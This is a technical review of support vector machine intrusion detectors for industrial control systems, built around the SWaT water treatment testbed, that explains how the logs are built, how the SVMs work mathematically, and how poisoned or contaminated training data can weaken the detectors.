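# SVM intrusion detectors in industrial control and cyber-physical systems, and the poisoning of their training data

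## Intrusion detection in industrial plants and the logs it learns from

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the sensors, actuators, controllers and operator stations that run an industrial process, such as treating water or refining oil. Sensors measure the process, and actuators, which are mostly valves and pumps, change it. An ICS is one kind of cyber-physical system, which is any physical process run by networked computers. The term also covers power grids and the heating of large buildings. An attacker who gets into the network can overflow a tank or run a pump dry without entering the plant. An intrusion detector is a program that watches measurements or network traffic for signs of such interference and raises an alarm.

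Engineers often build these detectors with machine learning. A training program uses logged data from the plant to fit a rule for telling normal operation from attacks. Many detectors use a support vector machine (SVM), which places a boundary between or around groups of data points. Anyone who can change the log before training can also change the rule, so that the detector misses attacks or raises false alarms. Published results seem to conflict on how much change this takes. A 2017 theorem shows that a single altered record can ruin a linear SVM, the simplest kind. But *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems under Training-Time Data Contamination* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding attack records equal to as much as 10% of a water plant's normal training data reduced an SVM's performance only a little.

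### From a water tank to a row of data

The plant in that experiment is the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). It is a small working plant that filters about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages. Its 2015 log remains one of the most widely used benchmarks in the field, according to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026). *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment Systems* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team recorded the log, in enough detail to trace a single measurement from the water to the table of training data.

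In the first stage, raw water flows into a tank, and a sensor named LIT-101 measures its level in millimetres. The reading travels over a ring-shaped network to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that controls this stage. Based on the readings, the PLC can open or close the valve that lets water in, or start or stop the pump that sends water to the second stage. A separate network links the six PLCs to the supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) describes how the level then appears on an operator's screen and is stored in the historian, a database of the plant's past sensor and actuator values. SWaT's historian saved one value per second.

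To build the dataset, Goh and colleagues exported a separate file for each sensor and actuator. Each entry held a server name, a sensor name, a value, a time stamp and three fields headed "questionable", "annotated" and "substituted". They removed those three as redundant and combined the rest into one table of 51 columns and 946,722 rows, covering 11 days. Each row is a record, or feature vector, of the plant at one second. It holds the tank level, the inflow, the valve position, the pump states and the readings from the other five stages.

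Each row also needs a label. SWaT ran without attacks for seven days, and the team launched 36 attacks over the remaining four. (The university's dataset page, SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, lists 41 for the same four days, and later papers use either number.) The team recorded when each attack started and ended, and used those times to label the rows by hand. Attack records are commonly labelled +1 and normal records −1.

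Before training, Ozbek and colleagues dropped the time stamps, invalid rows and seven columns whose values never changed, which left 44 numbers per record. They then rescaled each column so that its smallest value in the training data became 0 and its largest became 1. If the tank level ranged from 500 to 900 mm, a reading of 700 mm would become 0.5. The SVM receives the 44 scaled numbers with no information about where they came from.

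### Signatures, physical models and data

The oldest way to detect an intrusion is to match activity against signatures, which are patterns from known attacks. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues, 2024), a review of 65 works, contrasts this with anomaly detection, which looks for behaviour that departs from the expected. Anomaly detection may detect new attacks that signature matching misses, but it requires a description of expected behaviour.

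That account can come from physics. The tank's level one second from now should equal its present level plus the net inflow during that second divided by the tank's cross-sectional area. A detector of this type computes the prediction, subtracts it from the measurement and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. In one SWaT attack, the team shut off the pump that empties the tank and held the reported level at 700 mm for 12 minutes. With water still flowing in and none flowing out, the real level had to rise, so the gap between the predicted and reported levels would grow every second. The drawback is that someone has to write and calibrate such equations for the dosing, the filters and the membranes as well as for the tank.

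Data-driven detectors learn regularities from the log instead of using equations. If the level has always risen while the valve was open and the pump was off, a record that breaks this pattern will stand out. SVMs come in two forms for this purpose. A two-class SVM trains on records labelled normal or attack and looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. A one-class SVM trains on records that its builders assume are normal and flags anything outside the region those records occupy.

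### Many normal records, few attacks

A plant that logs once a second adds 86,400 records a day, and on almost every day all of them are normal. Operators don't stage attacks on a working plant, so when something odd happens, they may never learn whether it was an attack or a fault. Goh and colleagues therefore argue that real facilities could not supply accurately labelled data. The SWaT testbed could, because the people who attacked it also logged the attacks.

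SWaT's attack class is less varied than its size suggests. The cleaned pool that Ozbek and colleagues used has 395,298 normal records and 54,621 attack records, so attacks make up 12%. At one record a second, the attack records cover about 15 hours, but they come from a few dozen attacks. Of the 36 attacks that Goh and colleagues list, 26 targeted a single point in a single stage. Records one second apart in the same attack are nearly identical. The next real attack may resemble none of the recorded ones, which is a good reason to train on normal records alone.

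The labels also miss the after-effects of attacks. The 12-minute attack on LIT-101 accounts for about 720 attack rows, but the tank's readings settled only about two hours later. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks and PCA* (2019) reports the same slow recovery after another attack on that tank. Since the labels follow the start and end times of the attack, thousands of rows from the disturbed period afterwards are labelled normal. An alarm during those hours counts as a false alarm, although an operator might find it useful. Ozbek and colleagues drew their normal training rows from a pool that included the attack days, so their "clean" data probably contained some of these disturbed rows.

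### Counting a detector's errors

A detector can go wrong by calling an attack record normal or by calling a normal record an attack. The missed-attack rate is the share of attack records that the detector calls normal. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal records that it calls attacks. Suppose that a detector processes 10,000 records, of which 200 come from attacks:

| | Detector raises alarm | Detector stays silent | Total |
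|---|---|---|---|
| Attack records | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Normal records | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |

The missed-attack rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%, and the false-alarm rate is 98 out of 9,800, or 1%. Accuracy is 98.6%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 98%. For this reason researchers prefer the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of alarms that are real (160 of 258, or 62%), and recall is the share of attack records caught (160 of 200, or 80%). F1 is 0.70 here, and 0 for the detector that never raises an alarm.

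F1 depends heavily on how common attacks are. If only 20 of the 10,000 records were attacks and the two error rates stayed the same, the detector would catch 16 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms, so precision would drop to 14% and F1 to about 0.24. An F1 score from SWaT, where attacks make up 12% of the cleaned pool, therefore overstates how well a detector would do in a plant that may go years without an attack. At one record a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% would also mean 864 false alarms a day. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives, and warn that alarm errors distract staff and can cause needless shutdowns.

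Detectors with similar F1 scores can also make different errors. On clean data, two of the detectors that Ozbek and colleagues tested, one based on local density and one on angles between points, had F1 scores of 0.876 and 0.874, but the first missed 14% of attack records and the second missed 20%. A missed record is not necessarily a missed attack. With one record per minute, a detector that flags only the last minute of a 12-minute attack misses 11 of the 12 records but still raises the alarm, though perhaps too late to prevent damage.

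### Poisoning and evasion

An attacker can defeat a learned detector by evasion after training or by poisoning before it. In evasion, the attacker leaves the detector unchanged and disguises the attack, for instance by keeping the reported tank level within its usual range while the real level climbs. In poisoning, the attacker alters, adds or relabels training records so that the detector itself comes out wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, placing poisoning at the training stage and evasion at the deployment stage. A false reading that evades the detector can also poison it if the historian stores the reading and it is used as normal data in the next training run.

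*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, describes three kinds of change to training data. An attacker can alter values in existing records, such as the stored tank levels of one afternoon, add records, such as rows from an attack, or change only the labels, so that attack rows are marked as normal or normal rows as attacks. For a one-class SVM, adding and relabelling are nearly the same, because the training set has no label column and every record in it is treated as normal.

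Cinà and colleagues also distinguish two attacker aims. In an integrity violation, the attacker's activity goes unnoticed while everything else works as before, so an intrusion detector misses attacks. In an availability violation, the system stops being useful to its owners. This happens quickly to a detector that raises so many false alarms that operators ignore it or switch it off.

An attacker's budget is the number or share of records they can control. Attackers with equal budgets may do very different damage, depending on how they choose their records, and a skilled one calculates which values will move the boundary furthest. Contamination refers to bad records that reach the log by accident, or through someone who copies in attack data without any such calculation. Ozbek and colleagues tested contamination by adding attack records, chosen at random or by closeness to the average normal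 record, or by blurring normal records with noise. They describe all three methods as weaker than an attack that optimises its records with full knowledge of the detector. They also found that earlier work on attacks against ICS detectors had dealt mostly with evasion. The poisoning studies they cite in this field concern neural detectors that keep learning while in service, so the more common practice of training offline on exported logs had received little attention.

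### Where a log can go wrong

Bad records can enter at any step between the tank and the data table, starting with the sensor or its connection. *DAICS* (2020) describes a SWaT attack in which the reported water level fell by 0.5 mm a second for seven minutes, ending 210 mm too low. The historian stores whatever value it receives, so a spoofed level looks like any other in the log. Sensors also fail without an attack. In a 2023 run of the university's second testbed, a water distribution network called WaDi, the staff set one tank's flow rate to zero to avoid triggering a faulty sensor. A detector trained on that run would learn zero flow as normal for that tank.

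Someone with write access to the historian can change past values without changing the number of records. The plant keeps running normally, so operators have no reason to look. One of the three fields that Goh and colleagues deleted was "substituted", which, judging by its name, marks values that someone has replaced. Deleting the fields was harmless in a testbed they fully controlled, but a plant that drops "substituted" during export loses one of the few traces that tampering might leave.

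Training data is most easily corrupted by accident through its labels. If nobody noticed an attack, or someone recorded the wrong hour for it, its records enter the archive as normal. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page shows that the university reissued WaDi's attack table in 2019 with corrected dates, and removed readings from periods when the plant had been unstable. The first version of SWaT's "normal" log opened with 30 minutes in which staff were draining the tank for maintenance, so LIT-101 changed with no recorded flow in or out. A later version cuts those minutes, but a detector trained on the first version learned that a tank emptying with no recorded flow is normal.

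Merging files from different exports can cause labeling errors. WaDi's label file marks attacks with −1 and normal operation with 1, the reverse of the convention above. Merging it unchecked with a log that uses +1 for attacks would reverse every label in one of the two. A less obvious error occurs when clocks disagree by a few minutes, which shifts the attack window onto the wrong rows. Ozbek and colleagues list misaligned event windows and unsafe merging among the ordinary ways attack data could end up in a normal archive without deliberate poisoning.

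Retraining is the last weak point. Plants change as filters age and pumps wear out, so a detector trained on last year's data gradually stops matching the process. Moriano and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to merge new records with the old ones and train again. Some systems retrain at fixed intervals on the most recent data, whether or not anything has changed. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend continuously updating with new plant data, and in the same passage tell operators to watch for data poisoning. These recommendations conflict unless someone inspects the new records first, because an attacker who controls a few sensors also controls part of the next training set.

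Automatic retraining can contaminate a log even when the attacker is not trying to corrupt the detector. If the system labels every record that raised no alarm as normal, the 40 missed attack records in the table above would join the 9,702 normal records in the next training set and make up 0.4% of it. They are also the attack records that the old detector scored as most similar to normal operation.

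## How a support vector machine is trained into a detector

Engineers turn a plant's log into an SVM detector in four steps. They decide which numbers make up a record, bring the columns to a common scale, fit a boundary, and choose how far past the boundary a record must fall to trigger an alarm. Most of the mathematics is in the fitting, but every step affects how much harm a bad record can do.

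### Choosing what goes into a record

One row of the historian records the plant at a single second, so it can't show change. In the SWaT attack that froze the reported tank level at 700 mm, each row looked ordinary, and only a long run of rows looked wrong. Engineers therefore often join consecutive rows into a window and treat it as one record. Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, trained a one-class SVM on SWaT's seven days of normal operation, sliding a window along the log one row at a time. Each row held 52 values, so a four-row window became a feature vector of 208 numbers.

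Longer windows reveal slower changes, but they also lengthen the vector, and SVMs tend to do badly on very long vectors. Inoue and colleagues therefore tried only windows of two and four entries. Four entries cover four seconds, which is short for a water plant. If an attacker lowers a reported level by 0.5 mm a second, as happened in one SWaT attack, the level differs by only 1.5 mm between the first and last entries.

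Sliding windows also spread each altered historian row across several feature vectors. With a four-row window, one altered row changes four feature vectors, or fewer near the ends of the log. An attacker's budget can therefore look four times larger when counted in feature vectors than in historian rows.

Some columns hold states instead of quantities, such as whether a valve is open, closed or moving. Coding these states as 0, 1 and 2 would put open twice as far from moving as from closed. In *A Practical Guide to Support Vector Classification*, Hsu, Chang and Lin (2003) recommend one column per state, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others.

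### Putting the columns on one scale

An SVM works with distances and products between records, so a column with large numbers dominates the rest. SWaT's tank levels run to hundreds of millimetres, while some of its flow readings stay near 1. On the raw numbers, a 10 mm change in level would outweigh a complete loss of flow. Hsu and colleagues advise rescaling every column, as Ozbek and colleagues did, to the range 0 to 1 or −1 to +1. One of Hsu's users had 3,089 training records and 4,000 test records from astroparticle physics. With default settings, the SVM classified 66.9% of the test records correctly on raw data and 96.2% after scaling. Tuning the settings afterwards added less than one percentage point.

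New data normally has to be scaled with the values computed from the training data. When Hsu and colleagues scaled the training and test sets of a traffic-light problem separately, accuracy was 69.2%, against 89.4% with shared scaling. Inoue and colleagues found the opposite on SWaT, where they standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread. Their F1 score was only 0.2 to 0.3 when they applied the training log's means and variances to the attack log, and almost 0.8 when they used the attack log's own. They suggest that changes relative to the long-term trend carry more information than absolute values, which would fit a plant whose usual levels had shifted between the normal week and the attack days. However, a live detector can't compute the averages of a four-day log in advance. It would need a running average, which an attacker who controls a sensor could slowly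 shift.

Scaling to a fixed range also gives extreme values a lot of influence. If the level column runs from 500 to 900 mm and a faulty sensor once logs 8,900, the scaling program maps 8,900 to 1 and every real level to a value between 0 and 0.05. The column then has little effect on the boundary the SVM learns.

### Fitting a boundary between normal and attack

The linear two-class SVM gives each record x a score

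h(x) = w·x + b

where w holds one coefficient per column, w·x is the sum of the products of coefficients and values, and b is a constant. The detector raises an alarm when h(x) is positive. Training means choosing w and b.

If one boundary separates the attack records from the normal ones, usually infinitely many do. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, choose the one that leaves the widest empty strip between the classes, which they call the margin. They require y h(x) ≥ 1 for every training record x with label y, so attack records score at least 1 and normal records at most −1. The strip between those two scores has width 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so the widest strip comes from the shortest w that meets the condition.

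Plant data rarely separates so cleanly, partly because of disturbed rows labelled normal, like those in SWaT. Cortes and Vapnik therefore let records break the condition at a price, which gives what they call a soft margin. The usual price today is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y h(x)). An attack record with a score of 1.5 costs nothing. With a score of 0.4 it costs 0.6, although the detector still classifies it correctly, and with a score of −3 it costs 4. Training minimises

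½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ h(xᵢ))

where the sum runs over all training records. The term ½‖w‖², the regularisation term, favours a wide margin. The constant C, which the engineer sets, fixes the price of violations relative to that width. In scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, part of the manual for a widely used Python library, the developers call the default C = 1 a reasonable choice and advise lowering it when the data is noisy.

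A single sensor is enough to show the fit. Suppose that it read 0 and 1 during normal operation and 3 and 4 during attacks, and that C is 1. To avoid any loss, the reading 1 must score at most −1, so w + b ≤ −1, and the reading 3 must score at least 1, so 3w + b ≥ 1. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives 2w ≥ 2. The smallest possible w is therefore 1, which forces b to be −2:

h(x) = x − 2

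The detector raises an alarm for readings above 2, halfway between the highest normal reading and the lowest attack reading. The objective equals 0.5, all of it from the regularisation term. A flatter line doesn't lower the objective. For example, with w = 0.9 and b = −1.8, the regularisation term falls by 0.095, but the readings 1 and 3 each incur a loss of 0.1.

When C is 0.1, the penalty for those violations is a tenth as large, and the best fit becomes the flatter line h(x) = 0.5x − 1. The alarm threshold is still 2 because the four readings are symmetric around it, but the margin now stretches from 0 to 4, with two readings inside it.

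### Which records carry weight

Training programs often solve the problem in another form, called the dual, which assigns a weight α to each training record. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, give it as minimising

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ

where every αᵢ lies between 0 and C and the weights of the attack records add up to the same total as those of the normal records. The two forms describe the same boundary, and the weights show where it comes from, because

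w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

Each record contributes its own values to w, multiplied by its weight and by the sign of its label. Most records contribute nothing. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, sort training points by weight. Margin support vectors have a weight between 0 and C and lie exactly on the edge of the margin, where y h(x) = 1. Error support vectors have weight C and lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. Reserve points have weight 0 and lie beyond the margin on their own side. The four readings show all three kinds when C changes:

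| Reading | Label | Score, C = 1 | Weight, C = 1 | Score, C = 0.1 | Weight, C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | normal | −2 | 0 (reserve) | −1 | 0.075 (margin) |
| 1 | normal | −1 | 0.5 (margin) | −0.5 | 0.1 (error) |
| 3 | attack | +1 | 0.5 (margin) | +0.5 | 0.1 (error) |
| 4 | attack | +2 | 0 (reserve) | +1 | 0.075 (margin) |

With C = 1, w is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, as before. b is the average of y − w·x over the margin support vectors, and both give −2. Despite its name, an error support vector can be classified correctly. With C = 0.1, the reading 1 is an error support vector, but its score is negative, so the detector correctly calls it normal.

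Deleting the readings 0 and 4 from the training data would leave the C = 1 detector unchanged, but deleting the reading 3 would move the alarm threshold to 2.5. In larger data sets, the support vectors are usually a small minority. Cortes and Vapnik trained ten classifiers, one for each handwritten digit, on 60,000 images, and each had between 989 and 2,765 support vectors, or 1.6% to 4.6% of the training set. They consider a low count a good sign because, for data that a boundary can separate without errors, the expected error rate on new data is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training records. This bound assumes that training records and future records come from the same source, which stops being true when someone tampers with the log.

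The number of support vectors rises where the classes overlap, because every record that violates the margin has a nonzero weight. It also depends on the shape of the boundary. On a smaller set of 7,300 postal digits, Cortes and Vapnik needed an average of 200 support vectors per classifier with a flat boundary and 127 with a quadratic one.

A plant log has far more normal records than attack records, so the total penalty on normal records can greatly outweigh the penalty on attacks. scikit-learn lets the engineer multiply C by a separate factor for each class. In the cleaned SWaT pool, a factor of about 7 on attack records would give both classes the same maximum total weight. The factor depends on a record's label, so a normal record mislabelled as an attack could have seven times the weight it would otherwise have had.

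### Kernels

A flat boundary fails when both low and high readings point to an attack. Suppose normal readings lie around 5 and attacks push the sensor to 2 or 8. No single threshold separates them. But if an engineer replaces each reading x with the pair (x, x²), the rule "raise an alarm when x² − 10x + 21 is positive" is linear in the pair and raises an alarm below 3 and above 7. Cortes and Vapnik generalise this by mapping records into a larger space of features and fitting a flat boundary there, which is curved in the original columns.

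The larger space soon becomes unmanageable. Adding all squares and pairwise products to the 44 SWaT columns that Ozbek and colleagues used would produce 1,034 features. With 200 inputs and a polynomial of degree 4 or 5, Cortes and Vapnik note, the space may need a billion dimensions. A kernel avoids this. The dual form uses records only through products of pairs, xᵢ·xⱼ, and so does the score of a new record. A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that computes the product in the larger space directly from the original values. For one sensor, (x x′ + 1)² equals 1 + 2x x′ + x²x′², which is the product of the vectors (1, √2 x, x²) and (1, √2 x′, x′²). The computer evaluates the short expression and never builds the vectors. The score becomes

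h(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x) + b

where only support vectors contribute to the sum.

Hsu and colleagues recommend starting with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

which measures similarity. It equals 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The positive constant γ sets how fast it falls. With γ = 1, two readings that differ by 1 have a similarity of 0.37, and two that differ by 2 have a similarity of 0.02. A new record's score is then a weighted vote among the support vectors near it.

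The right γ depends heavily on the number of columns, as the search by Inoue and colleagues illustrates. In standardised data, two unrelated windows of 208 numbers lie at a squared distance of roughly 400. With γ = 0.001 their similarity is about 0.67, so the kernel can still distinguish degrees of similarity. With γ = 0.1 it is about 10⁻¹⁸, so a training window resembles little except itself and nearly everything new looks abnormal. With four-row windows and γ = 0.1, the F1 score was 0.21 for almost every combination of the other settings they tried. A detector that flagged every window would score about the same, because attacks take up about 12% of the log.

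Kernels also make training slow. According to scikit-learn, training time grows with between the square and the cube of the number of records, so doubling the log takes four to eight times as long. A week of one-second records contains 604,800 rows, which gives a kernel matrix with 366 billion entries. Engineers can thin the log or use a linear SVM, which trains in time nearly proportional to the number of records. Thinning discards most bad records along with most good ones, but each bad record that survives is a larger share of the training set and can have more influence on the detector.

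### A boundary around normal operation

The one-class SVM comes from Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues, who published it in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (2001). Each record x has a similarity score s(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its position in the larger feature space, and the detector raises an alarm when s(x) falls below a threshold ρ. Training on n records minimises

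½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ max(0, ρ − s(xᵢ))

The −ρ term pushes the threshold up, which tightens the region around the data. The term ½‖w‖² prevents training from raising every score and the threshold together by enlarging w. The sum penalizes each training record that falls below the threshold. The constant ν (the Greek letter nu), between 0 and 1, replaces C.

ν has a direct meaning, which follows from the dual weights in a few lines. At the optimum the weights add up to 1, and none can exceed 1/(νn). Every training record outside the boundary has exactly that maximum weight. If m records lie outside, their weights add up to m/(νn), which can't be more than 1, so m is at most νn. And since each weight is at most 1/(νn), it takes at least νn records with non-zero weights to reach a total of 1. So ν is an upper bound on the share of training records outside the boundary and a lower bound on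 the share of support vectors. With 1,000 records and ν = 0.01, at most 10 lie outside and at least 10 are support vectors. The guarantee counts records without regard to whether they really came from normal operation.

Take only the normal readings from the four-reading example, 0 and 1, and use the RBF kernel with γ = 1. By symmetry both have a weight of 0.5 for any ν below 1. The score is

s(x) = 0.5 exp(−x²) + 0.5 exp(−(x − 1)²)

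and the threshold ρ is the score of the training readings themselves, 0.68. A reading of 0.5 scores 0.78 and raises no alarm. A reading of 3 scores 0.009 and does. The region without alarms runs exactly from 0 to 1, much tighter than the two-class rule, which accepts everything up to 2. With two training readings this is far too tight, since a normal reading of 1.1 would trigger an alarm, but the shape of the region is the reason to use the method. Suppose that a new attack drives the sensor to −3. The two-class detector scores it −5, more firmly normal than any reading it trained on, because every recorded attack was high. The one-class detector gives it a score near zero and raises the alarm.

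A plant would choose the one-class SVM when it lacks labelled attacks, as most plants do. Staging a few attacks for training doesn't necessarily help, because simulated anomalies may not represent real ones, as Inoue and colleagues note. Where a plant has plenty of reliable labels and expects the same kinds of attack again, the two-class SVM can use information that the one-class SVM cannot. The usual drawback of the one-class approach is false alarms. Biggio and colleagues point out that such detectors treat anything unusual as an intrusion, while much unusual activity is harmless.

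The one-class SVM also needs clean training data. Scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection* describes the library's version as "known to be sensitive to outliers" and therefore not very good at finding bad records in its own training set. This warning seems at odds with the small losses that Ozbek and colleagues measured, but both can be right because the position of the bad records matters as well as their number.

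### Choosing the settings and the alarm threshold

Fitting an SVM does not set C, γ or ν, so the engineer has to choose them. For the two-class SVM, Hsu and colleagues recommend choosing C and γ by cross-validation. The engineer divides the training set into, for example, five parts, trains on four, measures accuracy on the fifth, and rotates until every part has served as the test set. The engineer repeats this for each pair of settings on a grid, with C from 2⁻⁵ to 2¹⁵ and γ from 2⁻¹⁵ to 2³, then searches more finely around the best pair and trains once more on all the data. The coarse grid has 110 pairs, so five-fold cross-validation takes 550 training runs.

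Five-fold cross-validation needs a change for plant logs. If the engineer assigns rows to the five parts at random, nearly every test row has an almost identical row one second away in the training parts, so accuracy looks better than it will be on a new day. Dividing the log into blocks of time avoids most of this problem. Cross-validation still measures agreement with the log, so if the log contains poisoned records, the engineer will favour settings that reproduce them.

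A one-class SVM may have to be tuned without labelled attacks. Inoue and colleagues had SWaT's attack log and used it to choose their settings. They tried 50 combinations of window length, ν and γ, then 4,204 random combinations near the best one. The highest F1 score was 0.796, with four-row windows, ν of about 0.0046 and γ of about 0.0008, and some combinations scored as low as 0.03. Because they reported results on the same attacks they had used for tuning, 0.796 is probably higher than a plant without recorded attacks could expect.

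The operator chooses the alarm threshold last. Training supplies a default, h(x) = 0 for the two-class SVM and s(x) = ρ for the one-class SVM, but the operator can change it. Requiring a score above 0.5 in the four-reading example moves the threshold from 2 to 2.5, which gives fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. To set the threshold, the operator can hold back a day of normal records and choose the score that only a tolerable number exceed. If nine of the day's 86,400 records score higher, the operator can expect about nine false alarms a day as long as the plant keeps behaving the same way. Unnoticed attack records in the held-back day would push the threshold too high. The sign of the software's output also needs checking. In scikit-learn, the one-class result is the score minus the threshold, so a negative number means an alarm.

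In a one-class SVM, ν sets an approximate false-alarm rate. The scikit-learn documentation describes it as the probability that a new but regular record falls outside the boundary. At ν = 0.0046, that would be about 400 records a day. Inoue and colleagues found false alarms on about 0.8% of the attack log's normal windows, or nearly 700 a day. The higher rate is unsurprising because ν limits errors only on the training data, and the plant's behavior had changed since that data was recorded.

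### A few records with unlimited losses

The hinge loss is a substitute for the number of training errors. Cortes and Vapnik first considered minimising that number, which counts a badly misclassified record the same as a slightly misclassified one. That problem is NP-complete in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. They replaced the count with the total distance by which records violate the margin, which makes the problem solvable with standard methods.

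A record's hinge loss, however, grows without limit as the record moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary. On the line h(x) = x − 2, the four clean readings have no loss, while a normal reading stored as 100 would have a loss of 99. The fast linear SVM in scikit-learn squares the hinge loss by default, which turns 99 into 9,801. Training can reduce such a loss only by changing w and b, which depend on the few records with non-zero weights, so a record with a huge loss becomes one of the few that determine the boundary.

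With an RBF kernel, similarities lie between 0 and 1, so in a one-class SVM the score s(x) is never negative and the loss ρ − s(x) never exceeds ρ, however far away the record is. A linear SVM has no such protection. C limits each record's weight, but the record enters w as that weight multiplied by the record's values, which C doesn't limit.

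## SVM detectors tested on plants, buildings and testbeds

The harm an altered training record does depends on how well the detector worked before. Researchers have tried SVM detectors on water testbeds, a simulated plant, a heating system in Ireland and several control networks, always with training data they assumed was clean. Most of the results date from 2015 to 2022. The teams counted errors differently, so their scores are seldom directly comparable.

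### A one-class SVM and a neural network on the same log

In 2017 Inoue and colleagues compared their one-class SVM with a neural network trained on the same seven normal days of SWaT. From the log up to a given second, the network predicts the next row. It gives a probability for each position of every valve and pump, and an expected value and a spread for every sensor. The detector adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities the network had assigned to what happened, so a surprising row gets a high total. If the network gave a pump a 99% chance of running, the pump adds 0.01 to the total if it is running and −ln 0.01, or 4.6, if it has stopped. The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

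On the four days with 36 attacks, the two detectors scored almost the same:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.983 | 0.678 | 0.803 |
| One-class SVM | 0.925 | 0.699 | 0.796 |

The network's results count single rows and the SVM's count four-row windows, so small differences between them mean little. The network took about two weeks to train and eight hours to process the attack log, while the best SVM trained in 30 minutes and processed the log in 10.

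Although the SVM's recall was 0.70 across attack windows, it flagged no window at all in 16 of the 36 attacks and more than half of the windows in only 12. The network missed 23 attacks completely and also flagged more than half of the windows in 12. The attacks that the SVM missed must have been shorter on average than the others, since together they contain at most 30% of the attack windows.

Both detectors usually succeeded when the attacker fixed a sensor at an abnormal value. In two attacks that set a flow reading to 0, the SVM flagged 100% and 93% of the windows. Both mostly failed when the attacker gave false commands to valves and pumps. Neither detected the attacks that opened the inlet valve of the first tank or shut off the pump that empties it. Slow changes were also hard to detect. When the attacker raised the first tank's reported level by 1 mm a second, neither detector flagged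 the attack, as one would expect of an SVM whose input covers only four seconds at a time. Yet the SVM flagged 36% of the windows in an attack that lowered a different tank's level by only 0.5 mm a second.

The SVM and the network sometimes missed different attacks. In two attacks that pushed a tank's reported level above its highest alarm mark, the SVM caught about 90% of the windows and the network caught none. In an attack that falsified one flow reading and one chemical reading, the network caught 94% of the rows and the SVM caught none. Inoue and colleagues could describe what the network tended to miss but found the SVM's behaviour harder to characterise.

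As with the SVM, the team tuned the network on the attack log, choosing the alarm threshold that gave the best F1. They also tried choosing the training length from normal data alone, by holding out the last normal day. The network did best on that day after about 13 passes through the data, but it did far worse on the attacks than one trained for 58 passes, so operators with no recorded attacks would have picked the worse detector.

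### Thirty-seven misspelt labels

The SVM's figures changed four years later. Inoue (2021), in *Errata*, reported that 37 of 449,919 rows in the dataset carried the label "A ttack", with a stray space. Some lines of the team's scripts read these rows as normal, and others read them as neither normal nor attack. Sophia White of King's College London supplied figures for the current version of the dataset:

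| One-class SVM on SWaT | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published in 2017 | 0.925 | 0.699 | 0.796 |
| Corrected | 0.984 | 0.674 | 0.800 |

The correction barely changed the SVM's F1 score, but it cut the implied number of false alarms over the four days from roughly 3,100 to roughly 600, based on about 54,600 attack records in the log. The 2017 paper had concluded that the SVM was more prone to false alarms than the network. The SVM's corrected precision equals the network's original precision, but Inoue gives no corrected figures for the network.

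Thirty-seven misspelt labels can't explain a change of that size. Each row belongs to at most four windows, so the misspellings affect at most 148 windows. Besides, a one-class SVM doesn't use labels. The SVM was trained on the normal week, and although Inoue calls the affected rows training data, 449,919 is the size of the log from the attack days. If only the spelling had changed, the SVM would have flagged the same windows. The published figures imply that it flagged about 41,300 windows originally and about 37,400 in the rerun, so something else about the data or the rerun must also have differed.

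The typing errors distorted the scores, and perhaps the choice of settings, which the team made by comparing scores. A two-class SVM would have been more vulnerable to these errors. If its scripts had read "A ttack" as normal, 37 attack records would have entered the normal class, and any that looked clearly like attacks would have had a large hinge loss.

### Attack examples from faulty controller code

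Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2018), in *Learning from Mutants*, made their own attack records to train a two-class SVM. They used a simulator of a water purification plant and introduced faults into copies of its controller code. They ran these faulty copies, called mutants, and recorded a trace of sensor data from each. The SVM then learned to separate these traces from those of the correct code. The researchers labeled each trace according to the version of the code that had produced it.

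They tested the detector with 55 attacks, some through the network and some through changes to the code, and it detected 85% of them, or about 47. This figure counts attacks, so it isn't comparable to the recall of 0.70 that Inoue and colleagues measured on windows. By the most generous count, which requires only one flagged window per attack, their one-class SVM detected 20 of 36 attacks, or 56%. This count overstates performance, because a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.8% will often flag some window of a long attack by chance. In one of the 20 attacks, the SVM flagged only 0.3% of the windows.

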